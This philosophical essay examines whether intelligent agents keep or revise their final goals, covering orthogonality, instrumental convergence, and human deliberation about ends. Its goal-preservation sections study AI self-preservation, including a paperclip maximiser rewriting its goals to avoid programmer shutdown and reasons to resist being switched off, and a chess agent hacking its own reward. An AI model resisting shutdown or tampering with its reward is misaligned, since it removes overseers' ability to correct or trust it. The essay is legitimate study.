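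The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, paperclips were never its final goal. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that instead", with some measure of worthiness built in.

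This answer is too easy, because it works for any behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that every policy is optimal for some utility function (another name for an objective like $U$), namely one that gives the highest score whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes. So if an agent thinks hard for ten years and changes its mind about everything, one can always say that it had a single goal all along. That description doesn't show whether the agent can judge goals. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending.

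The regress may also prove too much, since a similar one arises in logic. In a story by Lewis Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts that too but still refuses the conclusion, and no number of extra premises will change its mind. Most people infer that reasoning takes a capacity to draw conclusions, which is different from having one more premise, rather than that all conclusions are equally good. An opponent of the Humean view can say that judging goals is likewise a capacity, and doesn't consist in applying some further goal $V$.

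A Humean can reply that bad reasoning eventually produces false beliefs, such as predictions that don't come true, while it is hard to say what a bad final goal would get wrong. I think this is a good reply, but it depends on Hume's claim that desires represent nothing, so the regress argument can't support the position without that claim.

According to Häggström, this view fails only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. If the third condition does not hold, a paperclip maximiser could know that killing people is wrong and do it anyway. Philosophers dispute all three conditions.

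### Why an agent would keep its goal

The regress concerns whether one final goal can be better than another. A related argument is about what an agent would do if it could change its final goal. In the forecasts above, the paperclip agent expects 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 5 if it adopts the other one. It still has the paperclip goal when it makes this decision, so it keeps that goal. It would switch only if switching brought in more than 95 paperclips beyond those 5.

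More intelligence would improve the forecasts of an agent that judges outcomes by the number of paperclips, but it wouldn't make the agent judge them by hectares of land instead. Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity" and doesn't apply the term to subgoals.

Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proved a version of this for an idealised agent that can rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues went further and worked out when the result fails. In one of their models, the agent does two things at each step: it acts on the world, and it picks the utility function it will have at the next step. Its designers could have it score the future in either of two ways, here in simplified form:

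$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,u_1(h_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,u_t(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The first sum uses $u_1$, the agent's current utility function, to evaluate every step, while the second uses $u_t$, the utility function the agent will have at step $t$.

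One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest play earns the agent 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of 5. If the agent judges the future by the new function, using the command is worth 10, the maximum, so it exploits the bug. If it judges the future by its present function, using the command is worth close to 0, because it will no longer try to win, so it leaves the bug alone.

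The agent also has to foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, or it may undermine its own goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees such effects and judges them by its present utility function. They prove that for such agents *every* optimal policy essentially leaves the agent's behaviour unmodified, whereas Hibbard had shown only that at least one does. The chess agent that exploits the bug could be just as good at planning, so intelligence alone does not make an agent keep its goal.

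Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. An agent that drops a goal will fail to achieve it, but by the time it fails, the goal is no longer its own. They say the agent therefore never neglects a required means to a goal it has at the time.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now won't be.

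I think the critic is right if Marian's goal is for the wall to end up blue, whatever she wants by then. If she only wants to succeed at whatever she is aiming for at the time, she loses nothing by not pressing the button. AI researchers who discuss goal preservation usually have the first sort of goal in mind, but an agent doesn't get that sort of goal just by being good at finding ways to achieve its goals. Neither side claims that Marian would be mistaken about whether the wall is worth painting.

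### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Keeping one's goal is one of several aims that are useful for many purposes. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions, avoid harm and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. Bostrom generalised the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people often do things without one, such as filing tax returns.

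An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi illustrates the thesis. It can calculate more digits with more computers and none once somebody switches it off, so it has reasons to acquire computers and resist being switched off. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out, nobody has to program such aims in. Even a modest goal can produce them. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could use endless resources to check that there are 32, since each check makes it slightly more certain, unless checking has a downside or the agent has a better use for the resources.

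A very capable optimiser with a fixed final goal that it has never questioned would be expected to collect money or computing power even if nobody told it to. Such behaviour therefore does not by itself show that an AI system has begun to choose its own purposes.

Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to *promote* a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the alarming conclusions people draw from the thesis. Bostrom also accepts that an agent's situation matters, since one that arrives after powerful rivals have secured the resources may find that trying to get more isn't worthwhile.

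### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goal. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Part of its utility function might cover a situation so unlikely that storing that part isn't worth the resources. Other agents might care what its goals are, or might use them to decide whether to trust it.

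*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases in which other agents' reactions matter most. In one, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and what the programmers want.

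To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 60% chance that the programmers shut the agent down if it keeps its goal, in which case it makes nothing. Its expected output is then

$$0.4 \times 100 = 40$$

paperclips. If it visibly adopts the mixed goal, they leave it running and it expects to make 60. Judged purely by the number of paperclips, it should change. If the programmers couldn't see the change, it would gain nothing by it. Miller and colleagues accordingly list three conditions that cover most such cases:

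- The agent expects the change to pay off by the standard of its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its final goals. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly rewritten itself to hate any share below $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both have done this, they both get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to threaten it.

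A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal it would originally have strongly opposed. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, with each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that values thumbtacks, wants to eliminate paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new mixed standard, peace and a huge number of thumbtacks outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, even though each change looked good by the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by making sure, at the first change, that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal.

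These cases count against what Miller and colleagues call the *strong* orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment. A smarter agent understands bargaining better, so its intelligence influences which goals it ends up with. Under fierce competition, they suggest, surviving agents might all converge on nearly the same goals. The cases don't count against the *weak* thesis, on which each pairing is possible in at least some environment, because an agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to win others over and can keep whatever goal it has.

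These cases are consistent with the Humean view too. The paperclip maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips, and it never concludes that its programmers' wishes matter more than paperclips.

### From possible agents to trained ones

If these arguments are sound, an agent could be superb at planning and never question a trivial or terrible final goal. The arguments don't show that the systems companies train will be like that. Bostrom says his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system some particular goal might be very hard in practice. In 2012 he thought that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Since then, developers have built their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, and it is no longer obvious which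 would be easier.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason not to treat every combination of intelligence and goals as equally likely. Training, like evolution, shapes a system's skills and tendencies together, and it may almost never produce some combinations. But the argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because how evolution produced minds doesn't limit which minds are possible.

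*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis as saying that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If agents with most possible final goals would also tend to seek power, the paper concludes that developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that their own system won't, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will.

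The argument for goal preservation also assumes conditions that a trained system may not meet. The system must have a goal that concerns the future, foresee what a change would do to that goal, judge the change by its current goal, and have some influence over whether the change happens. During ordinary training, the developers' algorithm adjusts a model's parameters without requiring its agreement, so even a model that met the other conditions could protect its goal only by behaving in ways that affect those adjustments.

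## The view that general intelligence includes judging one's goals

Müller and Cannon accept that skill at finding means to an end can serve any goal, but they doubt that this skill alone could make an AI system a threat to humanity's survival. They argue that a system would need a broader intelligence to take control of the world, and that this intelligence would also enable it to ask whether its goal was worth having.

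### Two meanings of "intelligence"

They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises:

- The *singularity claim*: people may well build superintelligent AI one day, and they would be unable to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

If both claims are true, a system that nobody can control might have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The argument would then fail in the same way as this one: feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark.

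Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon take this to mean a greater degree of human-like general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that somebody has already fixed. It holds that any amount of this skill can go with any goal. So even if a system with enormous general intelligence would escape control, the thesis doesn't show which goals that system could have. This remains true if instrumental intelligence is one part of general intelligence, because the other parts might restrict the system's goals.

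An obvious way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind with all our abilities and more could be stuck with any goal at all. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, since people do rethink their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder why they bother. Standard accounts of moral responsibility even require that a person be able to respond to reasons for and against their actions, including moral reasons.

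Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, plays better than any human, but it poses no danger because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to work out that it runs on electricity, that its opponents have weaknesses, and that somebody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon call the range of things a system treats as relevant to its problem a *frame*, and they regard moving between narrower and wider frames as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can move to a wider frame and decide to lose so that both enjoy the game, or to stop playing because something more important has come up.

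They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive". The general's problem keeps changing. She has to work out which parts of the battlefield matter now, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

The comparison shows that "problem solving" covers very different skills, but it doesn't show that they include judging final goals. A general who abandons a battle still wants to win the war, and an optimiser with a fixed objective can drop a subgoal for the same kind of reason. The general would be judging a final goal only if she asked whether the war was worth winning. The adult who loses to a child comes closer to judging a final goal, though a follower of Hume would say that the adult cared about the child's enjoyment all along.

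Müller and Cannon's best example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligent program whose only goal is to win at Go. According to the people who warn about such systems, it could realise that it might win by bribing its opponent, and so decide to rob a bank. It could also realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly couldn't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to draw the line there, because they see no reason why a program that can work out that a bank robbery is relevant to a board game couldn't also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

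### Häggström's reply

Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He goes through Müller and Cannon's list of four things that might keep a superintelligent AI from rethinking its final goal and acting on the result.

| Possible obstacle | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The AI can't reflect on its goal | Impossible, since a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can |
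| It can reflect but doesn't | Unclear, and may depend on the design |
| It reflects but keeps its goal | The usual outcome, because it needs a criterion for comparing goals and uses the goal it already has |
| It changes its goal but doesn't act on the new one | Impossible, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to bring about |

So Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon about the ability but disagrees about its consequences. The exceptions he allows are mostly cases like those that Miller and colleagues describe, in which other agents give the AI a reason to change its goal. In his example, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the maximiser and any paperclips it finds. The maximiser obeys because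 that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that even this depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that follows *functional decision theory*, a newer and disputed theory, might refuse so that nobody gains by threatening agents like it.

Häggström's answer to the AlphaGo+++ example depends on what it means for a thought to be "accessible". It may mean that the AI can consider whether the thought is true, or that the AI can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player can consider anything that people can, including whether promises matter. But a smarter agent is less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so its intelligence leads it to reject as false the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.

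That works only if words like "utility" and "better" mean something different for each agent. But then an AI that denies that killing everyone is bad doesn't contradict the people who say it is, just as one person who says "I'm hungry" doesn't contradict another who says "I'm not". Müller and Cannon clearly have a shared meaning in mind. Häggström therefore tries meanings that don't depend on anyone's goal: perhaps killing all humans is bad because it breaks the Ten Commandments, or because it lowers the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The AI could easily see that either of these was true and still carry on, because it cares about winning at Go. The moral truth would change what the AI does only if it were objective, discoverable and impossible to know without acting on it, and Häggström doubts that it is all three.

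### Relativism, and knowing without caring

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument for existential risk. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If it were true, even the most intelligent system would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. But then, they say, someone who warns about human extinction could call it a risk only "in my ethics", and could not discuss it with someone who welcomes it.

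Häggström rightly calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of objective moral truths, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. People who share some concerns can argue about what those concerns imply. Warning someone requires even less common ground, since an engineer can tell passengers that their ship will sink without first proving that drowning is objectively bad.

The other assumption is that an AI might know what is right and not be motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible but think it needs a lot of defence. They question whether moral insight without motivation makes sense and whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous. The second doubt seems misplaced, because a paperclip maximiser is strongly motivated to make paperclips even if it has no moral motivation.

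Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the assumption by arguing that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and have no wish to follow their advice. Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other, so a system would normally acquire both or neither. Dung replies that this would give the system moral understanding but not a motive. However, Railton writes of being "appropriately responsive", which seems to include being motivated as well as understanding. Whether a learning system can acquire one without the other is partly an empirical question, and Dung leaves open whether training for very broad skills restricts the goals a system can end up with.

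Some philosophers accept *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41.18% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% rejected or leaned against it, and 65.35% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that can be known, it may seem that a superintelligence would have to be at least somewhat motivated to act morally.

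Dung argues that internalism gives no such guarantee, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists accept that some people can talk expertly about right and wrong without being motivated to act accordingly, but they deny that these people are making genuine moral judgements. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine didn't judge killing to be wrong.

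On whether such an AI could be dangerous, then, Häggström and Dung have the better case. A system would escape human control by being better than people at things like engineering, persuasion and planning. It would need to understand morality well enough to predict how people will behave, but it wouldn't need to act on it. Nor does the possibility that morality would restrain it remove the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any superintelligence would discover moral truths and obey them, and that this would make it safe, but a 10% chance of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then

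$$0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.07$$

or 7%. Even an obedient superintelligence might not be safe, since Müller and Cannon themselves think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

A system can be dangerous and still lack an ability. If the internalists are right, a machine that says killing is wrong and kills anyway lacks the capacity for genuine moral judgement, which people have. Häggström's claim that an AI would judge new goals by its old one assumes an agent with a single, clear, permanent final goal. He suggests that humans are more flexible only because they are confused about what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and so try out one after another until something fits. He gives a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose as one of the closest human approximations to the AI's steadfastness. Most people, including many addicts, would say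 that such an addict has lost the ability to weigh what matters.

### Could learning about the world change a goal?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that a general AI may well change its final goal as it learns. He distinguishes two senses of "autonomous". Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own manoeuvres, even though someone else set its purpose. Philosophers since Kant have used the word in a more demanding sense, to mean deciding for oneself what to aim at. Totschnig thinks a machine could be autonomous in that sense too, because its goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world.

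What a goal means depends on what else the agent believes. The philosopher Steve Petersen has pointed out that a paperclip maximiser must decide what counts as a paperclip. If it concludes that bent bits of wire aren't paperclips once it has used up all the paper and everybody who might clip it, it has a reason not to use everything up. Petersen thought designers might avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms also rest on theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If a nineteenth-century physicist had built a machine to map the currents of the aether, it would have had to decide what to do on learning that there is no aether.

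This part of his argument is convincing for goals that a system understands through words and concepts. It applies less well to a goal that a simple device measures, such as the reading on a factory's output counter, because even learning all of physics wouldn't change what the counter shows. The argument also mostly describes making a vague goal precise rather than judging whether it is worthwhile, since the machine that learns there is no aether to map doesn't conclude that mapping was a waste of time.

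Totschnig's other claim is about final goals. He says a general AI would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal gives anyone reason to pursue it only if some value justifies it. It would look for that value and drop its original goal if it found none. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, but Totschnig expects the AI to revise its goal whether it finds values in the objective world, its own reason, its evolution or its own will.

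A follower of Hume would reject the step from "nothing justifies this goal" to "I no longer want it". People who learn that their fear of spiders has no good basis often stay afraid. Similarly, an agent with a complete theory of justification might conclude that its own goal is unjustified and still pursue it. Totschnig has described one way a general intelligence could work, in which goals depend on judgements about what is worthwhile, but he hasn't shown that every general intelligence must work that way.

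He describes the result as good news and bad news: people needn't fear a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but they can't count on a superintelligent servant either. Häggström, drawing on comments by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests picturing an AI's goal as a point that moves when the AI revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If any sufficiently intelligent agent would find and follow the same moral truth, it could come to rest in only one place. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of stable goals, and designers would have to start the AI near a good one. The point might also never settle.

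### Deciding what to call intelligence

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, think that arguments about what intelligence really is often hide arguments about what people want from machines. They describe intelligence as a *thick concept*, one that both describes something and evaluates it. Calling someone "healthy", for example, describes their body and also approves of its condition, and people with different values draw the boundary differently. So a definition of intelligence can't be neutral about which behaviour is worth having.

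Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the assumption that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has the *instrumentality thesis*. They propose instead that working out which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could form its own view of an assignment and object to it. For example, a system assigned to make an app more addictive might ask whether anyone should want that. For Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the choice between obedient machines and machines that help people decide what to pursue is a question of values.

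Broadening the definition doesn't give any machine a new ability, and a researcher who dislikes the broader definition can call the ability to judge goals "wisdom" instead. The choice of words still influences what people measure. If an intelligence test supplies every system's goals, as Legg and Hutter's does, improving a system's judgement about goals won't change its score.

They also question whether judging goals is something a single mind does. They draw on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who regard democracy as a form of social intelligence in which people voice conflicting interests, try out a policy, and revise both the policy and its aims when they see its effects. Anderson's example is community groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Many allowed one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy with housework. The women used the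 forests most, so the groups left out the people who knew most about what forest management should achieve. Better planning towards the groups' existing goals wouldn't have corrected this, because they needed objections from people with other goals.

### How people reason about ends

People seem to think about what to live for without consulting a higher goal, although the regress argument implies that they need one. Several philosophers have tried to explain how people do this.

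David Wiggins argued that "means" is too narrow a translation in Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends. Translated that way, the remark seems to rule out judging one's goals, but Aristotle's phrase covers anything that contributes to an end, including things that would be part of achieving it. A long lunch with friends, for example, is part of what makes a holiday good, not a means to it in the way a drug is a means to relieving pain. Someone who wants a good holiday, or a good life, first has to work out what one would consist of.

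Henry Richardson develops this into an account of *specification*, which he distinguishes both from applying a rule and from finding means. Suppose $E$ is the set of outcomes that would satisfy an end as somebody first states it. To specify the end is to replace it with a more detailed one that only a smaller set of outcomes satisfies:

$$S \subset E$$

A goal can usually be specified in many ways. For a lawyer who gave up a practice to look after a sick parent, looking after the parent might mean being there all day, or it might mean arranging good treatment and making sure that friends visit. The lawyer also wants the parent to feel independent and wants to avoid resenting the arrangement. After a month, the lawyer realizes that constant company makes the parent feel like a burden, and decides to leave the afternoons free. The lawyer makes this decision by adjusting one goal to fit the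 others, without appealing to a higher goal, and in another case might adjust the others instead.

The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* seeks to explain how one can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, using Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which is good judgement about particular situations. It also extends the account to ends that people value solely for their own sake. Richardson (2012) works through examples in which deliberation leads someone to adopt an ultimate end, in reply to sceptics who say that people never think about anything so lofty and that philosophers invented ultimate ends.

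The philosopher Aurel Kolnai went further. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* places him with Bernard Williams among the few who hold that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The view has some merit. If a traveller knows how much an hour is worth, choosing between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one is arithmetic. The difficult part is deciding how much the hour is worth, which means deciding what to care about.

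People also revise their ends by learning more about them. The dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* argues that learning what the things one wants are really like can show that two desires conflict and that it would be irrational to keep both. For example, someone who wants both to be famous and to be left alone may learn what fame is like and see that the two desires conflict. The dissertation argues that pleasure and friendship can also change a person's ends. A person may take up birdwatching to please a friend and discover, by enjoying it, that it is worth doing for itself.

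Crifasi (1998) doesn't accept that such reasoning can do without a higher goal. Replying to Wiggins in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, he argues that Aristotle's text allows for a single highest end. People would still need practical wisdom to work out how to achieve that end in their circumstances, but all their deliberation would ultimately serve it. On this reading, Aristotle stops the regress at a highest end and doesn't show how to do without one.

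### Ends that consist in finding other ends

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, takes a different route, using only ordinary reasoning about means. His main example is Kate, a teenager who badly wants to do something with her life but doesn't know what. She wants to settle on a career, so she considers her options, chooses surgery and goes to medical school. In time she comes to care about surgery for its own sake.

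Schmidtz calls the wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends. The idea depends on separating the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but now that she has one, that is no longer her reason for operating on people. Similarly, a young academic may cultivate a love of writing because universities hire people who publish, and still be writing happily long after retirement.

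Schmidtz argues that surgery is not just a means for Kate, even though she chose it in order to settle on a career. An ordinary means loses its point when the further end disappears. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. Her wish to settle on a career also disappears, but only because she has fulfilled it, and her commitment to surgery replaces it.

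Williams thought that any chain of reasons must stop at one "which holds itself up". Schmidtz tries to show that the chain can close into a loop:

- Kate studies anatomy to become a surgeon, which she now wants for its own sake.
- She chose surgery as a way to settle on a career.
- Settling on a career was part of finding something to live for.
- Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive.
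- Survival allows her to go on being a surgeon.

Schmidtz argues that the circle isn't vicious, because each link is a claim about Kate's psychology or circumstances that could turn out to be false. The process starts with a brute instinct to survive, but later she also has reasons to survive. He compares such starting points to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to a building's foundations, which have to stay.

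Some ends serve this purpose better than others. Kate also loves jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and it will never give her the sense of competence that medicine does. A drug habit would damage her ability to pursue goals and to care about them. A hobby that takes no effort wouldn't hold her attention, while trying to end world hunger might overwhelm her. Schmidtz offers these as rough guides, like "buy low, sell high", and denies that there is a recipe. If nothing stands out, Kate may have to pick a career anyway and hope to grow into it.

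### Do these answers stop the regress?

The regress argument says that if a system uses a standard $V$ to choose between objectives, then $V$ is its real final goal. Schmidtz shows that this doesn't follow. Imagine an agent that chooses its objective with $V$ and then acts on whatever it has chosen:

$$U^{*} \in \arg\max_{U} V(U), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[U^{*}(h) \mid \pi\right]$$

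After the switch, the agent no longer uses $V$. If $V$ and $U^{*}$ later imply different actions, it follows $U^{*}$. Calling $V$ its real goal all along would be misleading, since that would predict the wrong behaviour.

However, $V$ still determined which objective the agent got. Schmidtz acknowledges this limit. He claims that final ends can be rational *as choices* and leaves aside whether the ends themselves are rational. Someone who finds purpose in persecuting a minority might complete the same circle as Kate, with a career, a sense of importance and a strong will to live, so completing the circle doesn't show that Kate's end is better. Humeans could accept nearly everything Schmidtz says.

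Specification challenges them more directly, because the lawyer revises each end in light of the others and none of them serves as $V$. A Humean will answer that "make my ends fit together" is then the highest goal. But fitting together is hardly something the lawyer wants in addition to the parent's comfort. It is closer to a way of thinking, like drawing a conclusion from premises, and Carroll's tortoise showed that treating a rule of inference as another premise leads to an endless regress. So people can reason about ends without an endless supply of higher ones. But two people who reason well from different concerns may still arrive at different sets of ends, each of which fits together perfectly.

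The paperclip maximiser has one end, and if its designers have stated that end precisely, it has nothing to specify and nothing to weigh the end against. More intelligence won't help, because this sort of thinking requires vague ends that conflict. Häggström is right that such an agent would keep its goal, and Müller and Cannon are right that people can do something it can't. People can do it because their ends are vague and conflict, which Häggström counts as confusion.

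A machine with several vague aims could, in principle, do what the lawyer did. It would need to propose more detailed versions of each aim, work out how each version affects the other aims, and revise them when the facts change. Nothing in the philosophy of specification suggests that this takes a human brain. When engineers reduce all the aims to one weighted sum before the system starts, they do the specifying themselves.

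Copying Kate is harder. A machine whose only aim was to acquire a goal could satisfy it at once by adopting the goal of counting to ten. Kate can't do that, because she gets bored, wants to be good at things and needs other people to depend on her. Schmidtz says any given desire could start the process as long as it creates a need for things to live for, so designers would have to build in something that creates that need. Harry Frankfurt, whom Schmidtz discusses, similarly says that people can't ask what to care about unless they already care about something.

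The machine would also have to become more committed to its choice over time. Kate picked her career with some hesitation, but years of practice change what she enjoys and who relies on her, until she wouldn't give it up. If a language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, ten thousand hours on one problem won't change it this way, and any attachment to the problem would have to come from its notes.

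## The view that optimisers cannot resolve hard choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang argues that agents whose aims have been combined into a single score can't recognise certain decisions as hard, and couldn't settle them as people do even if they did. If Wang is right, the gap between pursuing goals and choosing them comes from the design, and training the same design for longer won't close it.

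### Neither better nor equal

One of Wang's examples comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the German occupation of France, a student of Sartre's had to choose between leaving for England to join the Free French forces and staying with his mother. He wanted to avenge his brother, whom the Germans had killed, but his mother had nobody else to live for. Neither option seemed better to him, but they didn't seem equally good either.

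The *small improvement test* separates these two situations. Write $A \succ B$ for "A is better than B" and $A \sim B$ for "A and B are equally good". Equality has a simple consequence:

$$\text{if } A \sim B \text{ and } A^{+} \succ A, \text{ then } A^{+} \succ B$$

Suppose the Free French offer slightly better pay, which makes joining a better option than it was. If joining and staying had been equal before, joining would now be better than staying. It obviously isn't, so the two were not equal. Wang calls options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equal, and calls a choice between them hard.

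A choice can be hard in this sense without being important. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) points out that marrying the person you love is a big decision but may be an easy one, while choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday is a small decision that may have no correct answer.

Standard decision theory excludes such cases because it assumes *completeness*. This means that for any two options A and B, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A, and if both hold, they are equally good. The student's preferences do not meet this condition, so they are incomplete.

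### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose an AI agent has to book a holiday and scores each city out of 10 for cost (higher means cheaper) and for architecture. Lisbon gets 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona gets 5 and 8. Combining several objectives into one number like this is called *scalarisation*, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

$$S = w \cdot \text{cost} + (1-w)\cdot\text{architecture}$$

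With equal weights, both cities score 6.5 and the agent is indifferent. Then a Lisbon hotel cuts its prices, which raises the city's cost score to 8.2. Lisbon now leads 6.6 to 6.5, so the agent books it. A person who was torn between the cities may well still be torn.

Changing the weights $w$ wouldn't help, because each option would still get an ordinary number, and either one number is larger or the two are equal. A weighted sum can therefore represent a preference or a tie, but any improvement to either option breaks a tie.

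An engineer might tell the agent to treat any lead of less than 0.3 as too close to call. The agent would then stay undecided between Barcelona and the cheaper Lisbon trip, as a person might. But it would also be undecided between the same Lisbon trip at the old and new prices, since those differ by only 0.1.

Engineers often avoid weights at first by computing a *Pareto front*. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Lisbon at the old price drops out once the cheaper trip is available, while Barcelona and the cheaper Lisbon both stay. This looks promising, but the front includes far more than hard choices. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Imagine three shoppers who all like both fruits:

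- Ana always counts 2 apples as worth exactly 3 oranges, so the bundles are equal for her.
- Ben values an orange as much as an apple, so he prefers the second bundle.
- Chloe has no fixed rate of exchange and is torn.

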